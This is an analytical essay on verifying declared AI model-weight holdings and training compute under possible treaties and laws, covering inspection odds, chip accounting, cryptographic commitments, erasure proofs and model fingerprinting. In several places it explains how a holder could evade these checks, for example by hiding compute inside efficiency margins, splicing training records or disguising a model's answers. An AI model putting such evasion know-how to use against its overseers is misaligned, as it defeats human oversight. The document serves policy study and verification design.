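How much inspectors learn from finding nothing depends on how likely they were to find a hidden copy if there was one. Suppose that, before a visit, other evidence puts the chance of a hidden copy at 30 percent. Out of 1,000 such cases, 300 would have a hidden copy and 700 would not.

Suppose there is a hidden copy in 300 of 1,000 cases, and inspectors find it 90 percent of the time. They expose 270 copies and miss 30. They give a clean report in 730 cases, including the 30 they missed, so a clean report lowers the probability of a hidden copy from 30 percent to about 4 percent.

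Suppose there is a hidden copy of the weights in 300 of 1,000 cases, and inspectors have only a 1 percent chance of finding each one. They would expose three copies and miss 297. Of the 997 cases in which they found nothing, 29.8 percent would still involve a hidden copy, so an expensive visit would have barely reduced the initial suspicion of 30 percent. Reducing it to 4 percent would take about 230 such visits, and only if each had an independent 1 percent chance of success. In practice, if the first team misses a hiding place, the next team will probably miss it too.

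Nobody has measured how often inspectors would find hidden weights, so the 1 percent is only an illustration. It seems more realistic than 90 percent for an encrypted file that could be in any building in the country. The chance of finding a hidden warehouse of shells would also be well below 90 percent unless someone had told the inspectors where to look.

How much doubt to accept is a political decision. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the governments chose these numbers according to how much uncertainty they would accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections. Governments could bargain over the number of visits because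 each visit would have reduced the doubt. With a 1 percent chance of success, the difference between three visits and seven would hardly matter.

### The forgotten smallpox

Smallpox virus is an intermediate case. Scientists can store, label and destroy it like other physical material, but a skilled laboratory can grow any amount from a tiny sample. Taking that sample does not measurably reduce the original stock.

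After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, it recommended keeping the virus at only two places, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in the United States and the Russian State Research Centre of Virology and Biotechnology. In effect, the world's declaration of its smallpox listed only these two sites.

On 1 July 2014, a government scientist near Washington was clearing out a cold storage room he had used since 1992, because his laboratory was moving. He found 12 cardboard boxes at the back that weren't his, containing 327 glass vials, six of them labelled as smallpox. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2016), which ran the laboratory on the campus of the National Institutes of Health, later reported that the labels suggested the vials had been filled between 1946 and 1964. The building dated from 1968, so somebody must have carried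 them in, but the FDA couldn't establish who or when.

The CDC's laboratory confirmed overnight that the vials contained smallpox DNA, and two of the six still held live virus, according to Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH*. The CDC destroyed all six in February 2015 while WHO officials watched.

The list of two addresses had been wrong for 34 years, although the American government apparently hadn't been hiding anything. The FDA hadn't made a full inventory of its laboratories in 1980, when the authorised stocks were brought together, or in 2003, when the country introduced a programme to control dangerous pathogens. No one person was responsible for the room. In *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH* (Reardon, 2014), Inger Damon, who led smallpox research at the CDC, said the find highlighted a worldwide concern about undisclosed stocks. The virologist Peter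 Jahrling doubted that searching every laboratory would settle the matter: "You could lock down and count every ampoule and still not find it."

The case supports much of the argument about weights. Even if the two official smallpox stocks had been in perfect order, nobody could have learned from their records that there was more virus in a cardboard box in Maryland. If both repositories had destroyed their stocks in 1999, as the WHO had recommended, the world would have wrongly believed that the virus was gone, because live virus was still in the box.

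But smallpox remains easier to control than a file. Each vial could be in only one place at a time and carried a label, and a laboratory could identify the contents overnight. Growing the virus takes equipment and training, and doing it secretly is dangerous. Old samples eventually die, and files can become unreadable, but a file's owner can keep it usable by copying it.

Smallpox has since become a little more like a file, because its genetic sequence can be stored and copied. Researchers published the sequence in the 1990s, and in 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt a related virus, horsepox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. If someone could do the same for smallpox, destroying every vial would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone.

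The FDA's response is a good model for AI companies that want to declare their holdings honestly. The agency introduced a checklist for departing scientists, made one named person responsible for each storage unit, and planned a central electronic inventory with unannounced audits. With similar rules, a company could find a forgotten backup or a copy that a former employee left on a test server. The rules would also spare honest companies some false accusations, but they wouldn't reveal a copy that a company wanted to hide.

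### What stays scarce

Nuclear inspectors have always had to accept that anyone can copy the knowledge of how to build a bomb. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that this knowledge has often not been enough for a state to get one. The state also needed plutonium or enriched uranium, so the treaties concentrated on those. The paper finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights. A bomb design is a set of instructions, whereas weights are closer to the finished product and need only a machine to run on.

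Supporters of verification can reply that a hidden weight file is of little use without a machine that can run it, and that several other things a model depends on are also hard to hide. Although the file is easy to copy, chips, outgoing bandwidth, large training runs and people who can keep a secret all remain scarce.

Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The 1.05-terabyte model would run on two standard servers with eight Nvidia H100s each. They would fit in one rack and draw about 20 kilowatts, so a satellite would be unlikely to spot them. Inspectors would have a much better chance of finding large-scale use. If two servers could do the work of 50 people, secretly doing the work of 50,000 would take 16,000 chips and about 20 megawatts.

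Chips also can't be copied like files, so when one leaves a data centre, a count can reveal that it is missing. Baker suggests making it hard for chips to reach undeclared places. Inspectors would monitor the exits of chip factories and their purchases of materials, check inside for undeclared machines, track suppliers' sales for signs of a secret factory, and put cameras in declared data centres. This is feasible largely because the industry is so concentrated. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen plants that could make the more advanced kinds of chips in 2023.

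The weak point in checking completeness is the chips that companies have already sold. They aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them the way they might detect uranium, and smuggled ones may have no paperwork. Barnett adds that most computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast. A state can also load a hidden model onto chips it has declared for another purpose. To rule that out, inspectors would have to know what the declared chips were running as well as how many there were.

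Ansari reports that the size of leading models, which can reach terabytes, may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to notice than the theft of smaller files. A data centre that sends its customers a million words a second transmits about 6 megabytes per second. One terabyte of weights equals about two days of that output, so a sudden copy would stand out. A thief could make the copy less noticeable by sending one megabyte per second, which would take about 12 days.

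This helps a company catch thieves but is much less useful to inspectors who suspect the company itself. The company runs the network and can explain a large transfer as a routine backup. It can also carry the file out on a drive without using the network.

A model must be trained before anyone can copy it. Daley describes a large training run as a reasonably visible industrial event, which needs chips, power and coordination and can produce evidence before the model is finished. If inspectors observed all such runs, they would know which models should appear in a declaration, just as they can estimate from a chemical weapons plant's records roughly how much agent its owner has to account for. They could then detect that a state had omitted a whole model, but the state could still hide an extra copy of a model it had declared. Showing that every large model is on the list is therefore a more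 realistic goal than showing that every copy is.

Evidence has to come in time, because a system that detects a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning", as Daley writes. Observing large runs also reveals little about models trained before the observation began, and it may become less effective each year as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the low end, a run that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 1,200 in four years; at the high end, fewer than 30 in two years. The range is so wide that nobody can say with confidence how long observing large runs will remain reliable.

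Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate ways to expose violations. They say it is unclear how well any of the three would work, and that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more optimistic assessment, that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work for a wide range of claims.

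Part of this disagreement comes down to how many people would know about a violation. Suppose each of them has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so that year is more than 99 percent if 500 people know, but only about 3 percent if three do. A secret training programme may need hundreds of staff, and Barnett thinks that others would notice if top researchers disappeared into it, because there are relatively few of them. Copying a finished model might take only two people, one with the right password and one who asked for the copy.

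A state therefore runs considerable risks if it hides weights in order to use them widely, but very few if it puts one copy in a safe in case the treaty collapses. That copy is like the spare warheads a government keeps in storage while complying with a limit on deployed ones, except that warheads take up room and need maintenance.

### Models that anyone can download

A declaration adds little once a model's weights have been published. By Barnett's figures, the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which takes less than two and a half hours to download over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second. A state could truthfully declare that it didn't hold such a model and have it a few hours later.

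Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it. Ansari notes that nobody can fix its faults in every copy either, and that users can remove or forge the data showing where it came from. Barnett thinks that if the developer has shared the weights with only a small group, the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

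Open-weight models also make secret models harder to detect. A military laboratory could download a public model and train it further for cyberattacks, probably with less than 1 percent of the original compute. It would not need a large training run or a stolen file. The resulting model might be the most important one the state possesses, but inspectors could not infer its existence from production records. They would have to rely on finding the chips or on someone who knew about the model.

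Publishing model weights does make some hidden copies less valuable. A secret copy of a private model gives its holder an advantage only to the extent that it is better than the models anyone can download. If public models were a year behind, most of that advantage would be gone after a year. A declaration of private models would be worth checking for about as long as those models stayed ahead of public ones.

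## Tests that could expose a false declaration of models

Inspectors can't count copies of a file the way they count shells, but they might still detect a false declaration. Some of the tests that researchers have proposed check correctness, meaning whether a declared model is as described. Others check completeness by looking for undeclared models in use or undeclared training runs. Most trials so far have used commercial services or laboratory equipment whose operators weren't trying to deceive an inspector.

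### Committing to a list without showing it

A government may refuse to declare its weapons because an enemy could use a full list to choose bombing targets. In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a solution, using North Korea as their example. The state would write a complete declaration at the start but hand over only a *cryptographic commitment*, a short code that fixes the contents without revealing them. It would then reveal the declaration part by part as talks advanced, and inspectors would check each part on the ground.

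The National Research Council had suggested similar codes for individual warheads. A hash tree is a common way to cover a whole list with one code. The state computes a code for each entry, mixed with random characters, then joins the codes in pairs and computes a new code for each pair. It repeats this until only one code is left, which takes ten rounds for a list of 1,024 entries. The state can later reveal an entry, along with its random characters and ten neighbouring codes, so that anyone can recompute the final code. If the result matches the code the state handed over at the start, the entry was on the original list.

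The commitment helps most when other evidence turns up. Suppose a satellite spots an unknown bunker three years later, and inspectors ask the state to reveal its entry for the bunker. If the state left the bunker out, it can't add an entry now, because that would change the final code. Without a commitment, the state could wait to see what foreign intelligence agencies knew and then declare only that.

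An AI company could commit to its model holding in the same way. Its list would give each model's size, training compute and storage sites, with a code for each file. The company would publish only a code for the whole list. When inspectors chose an entry, the company would reveal it and produce the file. A computer that processes two gigabytes per second needs about nine minutes to compute the code of a 1.05-terabyte model. If 10 of 200 entries are false and inspectors choose 30 at random, they have an 81 percent chance of picking at least one false entry.

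Inspectors also have to check whether the model performs as described in its entry, without taking a copy. Baker and colleagues suggest a *trusted cluster*, a small data centre where the inspectors supply and guard the chips while the company controls everything that leaves the building. The company could let out only a short result, such as pass or fail.

Another option is *confidential computing*, a chip feature that runs only a program both sides have approved and keeps the data hidden from everyone else. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand attacks by a determined state. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of the technology in 2024.

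A matching file in storage still doesn't show which model is answering customers. Cryptographic proofs can show that an answer came from a particular model, but for models with billions of weights they can take hundreds of seconds per question. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) cut this to milliseconds by checking a sample of the calculation, though the proofs are somewhat longer. They also describe a procedure for resolving disputes when two servers give different answers. A referee has the servers find the first step on which they disagree, halving the range each round, and then checks only that step. For a calculation with a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds. The procedure works only if at least one server is honest.

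*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the idea to traffic instead of stored files. Taps on a data centre's cables would record codes for everything that enters or leaves, so inspectors could later compare the record with the work the operator declared. The design is schematic and doesn't address undeclared chips.

These methods make it risky to misdescribe a model, but a company can still leave a model off the list before it computes the code. The code can help prove the omission only after someone finds the missing model. If an employee hands over an exact copy, for example, the company can't claim that the model was on the list all along.

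### Proving that a memory is empty

A company that retires a model may want to show that a machine no longer holds it. In a *proof of secure erasure*, the inspector's computer sends the machine enough random data to fill its whole memory, then requests a short code computed from all of it. The machine can't compute the code before the request arrives, so it has to keep the data until then. Random data can't be compressed, so it leaves no room for anything else, and a correct code shows that the old contents are gone. In other versions, the machine generates the data itself with a calculation that is fast only if it uses the whole memory.

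*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports the first practical comparison of methods for erasing a device's memory. It covers methods that need no secure hardware or physical contact, for use on cheap internet-connected devices that might carry malicious software. The methods worked, although slow devices sometimes took several seconds. The best method depended on the device's speed and memory, the network and the level of security required.

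AI equipment has far more memory. At 10 gigabits per second, filling the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight H100 chips would take about eight and a half minutes, and filling a 20-terabyte drive would take almost four and a half hours. That seems practical for a few machines, but not for a whole data centre over one cable. Inspectors would also have to know each machine's true memory capacity. If a drive labelled 20 terabytes could secretly store 21.05, it could pass the test and still hold a 1.05-terabyte model.

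Even a perfect proof of erasure covers only the memory it tests. It can show that one machine no longer holds the model, as shredding the drives in front of witnesses would, but without destroying an expensive server. It can't reveal a copy that an employee made elsewhere the day before.

Erasure proofs may be more useful for reassuring the companies. A developer that has let inspectors test its model in a trusted cluster will want to know that the cluster kept no copy. The developer knows which machines received the weights and has watched everything that left the building, so in this case an erasure proof for those machines is much stronger evidence that no copy remains.

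### Recognising a model by its answers

A model cannot be queried while its weights are only in storage, but once it is in use, its answers can help to identify it because they follow patterns. For example, a model asked repeatedly to name a random animal tends to favour a few words, whereas the answers of many different people vary widely.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that relies on these habits and uses only the first token, a word or piece of a word, of each answer. The study covered 165 models available through OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many developers' models. For a typical probe, the first token was about as unpredictable as a coin toss, although a model usually has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from. Two sets of answers from the same model were roughly ten times closer than sets from different models.

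With 40 probes, the test had an *equal error rate* of 7.3 percent. When its threshold is set so that the two error rates are equal, it misses 7.3 percent of true matches and wrongly accepts 7.3 percent of non-matches. With only eight probes, or about 100 short questions, the rate stayed below 11 percent. The test was much weaker at recognising related models, assigning a model to the right family in 59.5 percent of cases, compared with 18.4 percent by chance.

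An error rate of 7.3 percent is good for a customer who wants to check one supplier, but inspectors searching for undeclared copies would need a lower one. Suppose they test 1,000 online services, ten of which secretly run a certain model. They would expect to flag nine of the ten, along with 72 innocent services, so only about one in nine flagged services would actually be running the model. If they added a second test with the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, both tests would flag almost nine of the ten and about five innocent services, a list short enough to investigate by other means.

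*One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) reviews several other designs:

- LLMmap trains a program to recognise models from their replies to factual questions, safety-related questions and mixtures of languages.
- Model equality testing sends the same requests to a suspect service and to a trusted copy, then compares the two sets of answers statistically. Irena Gao and colleagues, who developed it, found that 11 of 31 commercial services didn't match the published weights of the models they claimed to run.
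- ProFLingo uses specially chosen questions to test whether one model derives from another.
- Instructional Fingerprinting trains a secret question and a fixed reply into the model, so that its owner can recognise it later.

A secret question, like the tags that Fetter and Garwin proposed for permitted weapons, has to be added before the item goes missing. A developer could give inspectors such questions to help them find stolen copies, but it would have little reason to do so for a model it planned to hide.

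Newer tests need very little from the model. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from one-word answers, and the data released with it include a blind test from 2 October 2026. Such results need to be checked on models that weren't used to design the test. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) compared how many tokens different services counted in the same text. This method identified related models perfectly during development. When the researchers fixed its threshold and tried it on models they had set aside, it gave a usable measurement for only half the pairs, and among those it recognised only half of the related pairs.

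Inspectors have a better chance of exposing a false declaration if they can examine a model's weights. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites a comparison in which methods with access to the weights clearly outperformed those that relied on the model's answers, since answers vary from one attempt to the next. Such methods would help only inspectors who had already found a suspicious file and could open it.

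If a test finds a match, the service may still not hold the model, because it could be forwarding every question to the model's developer and selling the answers under its own brand. *One Token Is Enough* reports one service whose model carried a proprietary brand but was statistically indistinguishable from a model in Qwen, a family of open-weight models. This is probably innocent, because anyone may download Qwen. A match with a private model would justify asking its developer whether the service was a paying customer. If it wasn't, the developer's declaration would have missed a holder.

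Baker and colleagues warn that such tests can't reach models in private use, and that a dishonest holder might recognise the tests and disguise its answers.

### Adding up the chips' work

The graphite in an old reactor preserves a trace of how much plutonium it made. Chips keep no comparable trace of past training, so someone has to record their work as it happens. *Compute accounting* compares what a set of chips could have computed with what their owner says they computed, and a large gap suggests an undeclared training run.

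In an influential early proposal from 2023, Yonadav Shavit suggested that software built into each chip could occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Developers would keep enough records of each training run to show where those weights came from, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Inspectors would pick snapshots at random and ask the owner to explain them. If 1 percent of the snapshots came from a hidden run, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95 percent of the time.

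*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes attaching a secure processor to each chip to sign a receipt for every job and every idle period. An owner could add up the receipts to show, for example, that no run had exceeded a certain size or that the chips had run only physics simulations for a month.

The arithmetic is simple. Take 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the top speed of an H100. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they can perform

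10,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the owner can account for 97 percent of this, the missing 3 percent is about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or what 300 chips could perform over the full 90 days. That would be enough for an undeclared training run above 10^24 FLOP.

A 3 percent gap matters more when inspectors have to enforce a lower limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would ban training above a certain size, one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. At 10^27, a 3 percent gap could hide a banned run only if the owner had about 4.3 million such chips. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. To rule that out at a site with 10,000 chips, inspectors would have to account for all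 but 0.13 percent of the computation.

### Where the errors come from

In practice, chips rarely run at top speed, and nobody can read the number of operations off a meter. Baker and colleagues put the share of a chip's capacity that its owner actually uses at anything from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work and the equipment. They describe three ways to draw up the account:

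| What inspectors measure | How they compare it with the declaration | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hours during which the chips were active | They calculate how many hours the declared work should have taken on well-run chips | They have to know how efficient a good operator can be |
| Power that the chips drew | They convert energy into operations and compare the total with the declared work | The conversion depends on the chip, the type of work and the temperature, and training often repeats calculations |
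| Detailed patterns of power use and data traffic | They check that each hour's pattern fits a declared job | An owner might reproduce a job's pattern in less time than the job should take |

If inspectors slightly underestimate how efficiently an owner runs its chips, the owner can hide a large amount of computation. Suppose inspectors assume that a good operator gets 40 percent of top speed out of the 10,000 chips, but the owner secretly gets 44 percent. The owner can then finish the declared work in 91 percent of the time and use the rest for up to 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared work, while the declared work appears to account for every hour.

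Conversely, if inspectors assume 44 percent and an honest owner manages only 40, almost 2 million chip-hours are left unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such an owner become more efficient. Weather also affects training speed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, which is a large part of the 3 percent gap in the example.

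Another weakness of power readings, Ansari notes, is that they can give an approximate number of operations but can't, without other evidence, distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation or financial modelling. Researchers are now trying to get more information from them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports recordings of the electric current of Nvidia H200 chips during training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work. Some recordings contain short episodes of training hidden inside what the operator had declared as ordinary use. This is the right kind of test because it imitates a false declaration, though cheating in a laboratory is likely to be easier to spot than cheating by a government with time to prepare.

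Inspectors also need to check that the declared work is real, because an owner could invent jobs to account for the gap. They can ask the developer for the snapshots saved during training and repeat the calculation between consecutive snapshots on a trusted cluster. If a run has 1,000 such stretches and 50 are false, repeating 60 chosen at random gives about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one and takes 6 percent of the original computation.

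Random checks work less well against records pieced together from different runs, because the calculation might fail only where two pieces meet. If only one of 1,000 stretches contains a false join, 60 checks have just a 6 percent chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little computing on every stretch, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. They also suggest requiring the developer to use starting weights and an order of training data that are demonstrably random, so that it can't arrange them to produce a chosen result. Researchers have tried such defences only in limited experiments, and new tricks may defeat them.

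Some of these problems would go away if chips couldn't be combined for a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text to users, but not the far larger amount of data that chips exchange when they train a model together.

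For a model with 1.05 trillion weights, one full exchange of updates at two bytes per weight comes to 2.1 terabytes. A link limited to 6 megabytes per second could carry about a million words of text each second, but it would need four days for that exchange, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges. Developers could reduce this delay by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often. The limit also doesn't stop a group from training alone. At top speed, 128 chips would reach almost 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

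### What the account can't count

Even a perfect account would only partly test a declaration of models. It would limit how many large models the owner could have trained from scratch. The 10,000 chips could have trained at most 77 models of 10^24 FLOP each in 90 days, and with a gap of 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, at most two models of that size could be undeclared. This limit is useful evidence about whether the declaration is complete.

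The limit doesn't apply to copies or stolen models, since acquiring them takes no training. It is also of little use for derivatives that take little compute to make. If adapting an existing model takes 1 percent of 10^24 FLOP, the same gap is enough compute for more than 200 derivatives.

The account would also not reveal the use of a hidden copy. The 1.05-terabyte model runs on 16 chips, or 0.16 percent of the 10,000, which is well within the margin of error. Of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues examine, only security features inside the chips and taps on the connections between chips might detect such small-scale use, because they record what each chip does instead of estimating a total from outside.

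The result also holds only for chips that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues write that a system of checks is only as strong as its weakest one, because a cheat will choose the check that is easiest to avoid. If a state has a secret data centre, perfect accounts for all the others would not reveal it. A careful cheat might also split the work, hiding some of it within the margin of error at declared sites and the rest on undeclared chips.

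### How ready the methods are

In 2023, Baker compared AI with nuclear arms control and concluded that preparation could make the main foreseeable problems of checking large-scale training no harder than those nuclear inspectors had managed. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, for example, so states might also agree to disclose their data centres. He estimated that inspections would cost about as much as those under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or less. He advised developing secure ways to inspect chips and starting with an incomplete system that governments could expand, as they expanded nuclear inspections from research reactors to all nuclear facilities.

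*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published in November 2024, is more cautious. It estimates that most of the methods it covers still need years of research, and it calls the mutually trusted data centres needed to repeat calculations "a tall order". But engineers could probably design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. Until such technology is ready, inspectors could fill some of the gaps by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras.

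The report came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone. MIRI's *Summary*, published in March 2026, still warned that outside measurements such as power use are hard to make reliable against a determined cheat. It recommended more research on secure chips and trusted computing equipment.

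Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research institute, after 18 interviews with experts. They found plausible answers to every problem they identified, and thought that states could eventually have six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: features inside the chips, taps on the data passing between them, and sensors for power and other physical signals. States could probably evade these three until research made substantial progress. The other three rely on people, and governments could start using them much sooner.

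*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford, gives the most specific estimate: states can't verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They would need to install purpose-built monitoring equipment in data centres and build at least one data centre that both sides trust. The estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. For AI in weapons, the paper expects verification to remain limited even after five years.

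The general agreement between these reports is less reassuring because some of the same people wrote them. Miles Brundage worked on both the RAND and Oxford papers, and Aaron Scher on both the MIRI and Oxford papers. The RAND paper appeared before formal peer review. Most of the estimates are expert judgements about equipment that nobody has yet built or attacked.

Funding is another reason for caution. Baker and colleagues report that secure processors of this kind received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and that another $2 million to $10 million was announced in 2025 for related hardware. A precise account might need a sensor on every AI chip, and Nvidia was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. Five years of serious effort would need far more money, and the five years would begin only once that effort was under way.

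### Asking the people who know

Whistleblowing and interviews require no new technology and could reveal any kind of false declaration. Large projects involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' own papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres or supply the equipment.

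A state that wanted to hide a violation could watch employees' homes and computers, so reporting it through an anonymous website might not be safe enough. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the company couldn't tell who had talked. Inspectors could choose names from publications and social media to check that the company wasn't keeping the best-informed people away.

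During a visit, an employee could use a computer to privately read the parts of the company's declaration that concern their own work. Many people may know something that contradicts a declaration without realising that it matters. An engineer might use a model every day that isn't on the list, or know that a training run lasted twice as long as the company stated. A company representative would supervise the computer without seeing its screen. Inspectors would take away only a code for checking that the company had shown the employee the same declaration it gave the inspectors. This would test completeness more directly than most technical methods do.

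Money could encourage whistleblowers to report false declarations. Baker and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Its rewards are 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. Rewards may also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when inspectors can confirm a claim independently. They also list asylum or refugee status as a possible incentive.

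Interviews would work even on people who don't intend to reveal anything. Inspectors could ask many employees the same narrow questions and look for contradictions. An agreed list of topics would protect the company's secrets. Baker and colleagues think that a well-prepared group might still lie successfully. They note that more reliable lie detectors would help, but don't recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

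Baker and colleagues don't expect witnesses to reliably reveal small-scale use of a powerful model, because it takes only a few people. Even large projects may have fewer witnesses as AI systems take over more of the engineering, although managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres would probably remain. A construction worker may well notice an undeclared hall full of chips, but is unlikely to know about an extra copy of a model.

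## What AI laws and draft treaties have asked to be declared

Witnesses and chip records can expose a false declaration only if someone was required to make one. For about 15 months, an American executive order required the largest AI developers to report who possessed the weights of their models. European and New York rules require other information from developers, and the most detailed draft treaty on advanced AI would require states to declare chips instead.

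### The American order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. According to the text on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, the Commerce Department was to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models. The companies had to describe their training activities and safety test results. They also had to report "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and the physical and digital measures protecting them.

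These duties began at 10^26 operations of training compute. At top speed, 10,000 H100 chips would need almost four months to perform that many. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

The question about possession was close to a request for a declaration of model holdings. To answer it fully, a developer would have had to name any cloud company or customer with its own copy. But the order didn't require developers to report how many copies existed or where they were. Only developers had to answer, so the department would have had no second list to compare with theirs.

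The order was more specific about hardware. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order also required the department to propose rules for American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. These reports would have been an independent source of information, like the separate measurements that the sender and receiver of nuclear material each make of a shipment.

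The department began by sending a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified itself. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described it as a way to learn about some of the companies' most sensitive projects, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

In September 2024 the department proposed turning the survey into quarterly reports covering the past three months and plans for the next six (Federal Register, 2024). A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to confirm in seven consecutive reports that nothing had changed. The department would then have sent follow-up questions (Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, 2024), which companies would have had 30 days to answer (Baker Botts, 2024).

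The Defense Production Act also gave the government strong powers to check companies' answers. According to the Federal Register, officials could inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. A government can enforce its own laws at home, while international inspectors usually need a state's cooperation to enter an undeclared building. But these powers would have been most useful once officials had reason to suspect a particular company, and a copy of a file left out of a declaration gives them little reason for suspicion.

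President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The department had not finalized its proposal, so the quarterly reports never began. The revocation ended the instruction to collect information about weights and clusters, but the Defense Production Act remains in force and a later president could use it again. The law keeps companies' survey answers confidential, so the public can't tell what they reported or whether any company left out a model.

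An executive order issued in June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government access to certain advanced models for 30 days before release. A classified testing process determines which models qualify. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licences or permits, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* describes it as broader than Biden's order, which didn't encourage developers to share the models themselves. Officials may therefore learn much more about each model they receive, but the new order is a weaker way to get a complete account because they may learn nothing about the models they don't receive. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part.

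### Europe's list and New York's register

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes 10^25 operations of training compute or the provider learns that it will. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed that threshold by 2025, beginning with GPT-4.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for risks large enough to affect the whole European market. If the Commission disagrees, it adds the model to a public list that leaves out trade secrets. The provider must also keep documents showing the model's size, training compute and energy use, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request.

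The AI Office can demand further information and test the model, through its ordinary interface or by examining its source code. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a model that it believes belongs on the list, and the Commission can add a model without waiting for the provider. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers help check whether a known product is missing from the list, but they don't reveal how many copies of it exist. The Act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

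The closest European equivalent of a storage list is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Its security measures include keeping an internal register of all devices and locations where a developer stores the weights of unreleased models. Like the FDA's planned inventory after the smallpox find, the register could help an honest company locate a forgotten copy.

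New York's RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI, requires much less. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, have to register by identifying themselves and their owners to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek penalties in court. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November, and the rest of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state learns which companies to supervise, but it doesn't get a list of each company's models or their copies.

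### A draft treaty that counts chips

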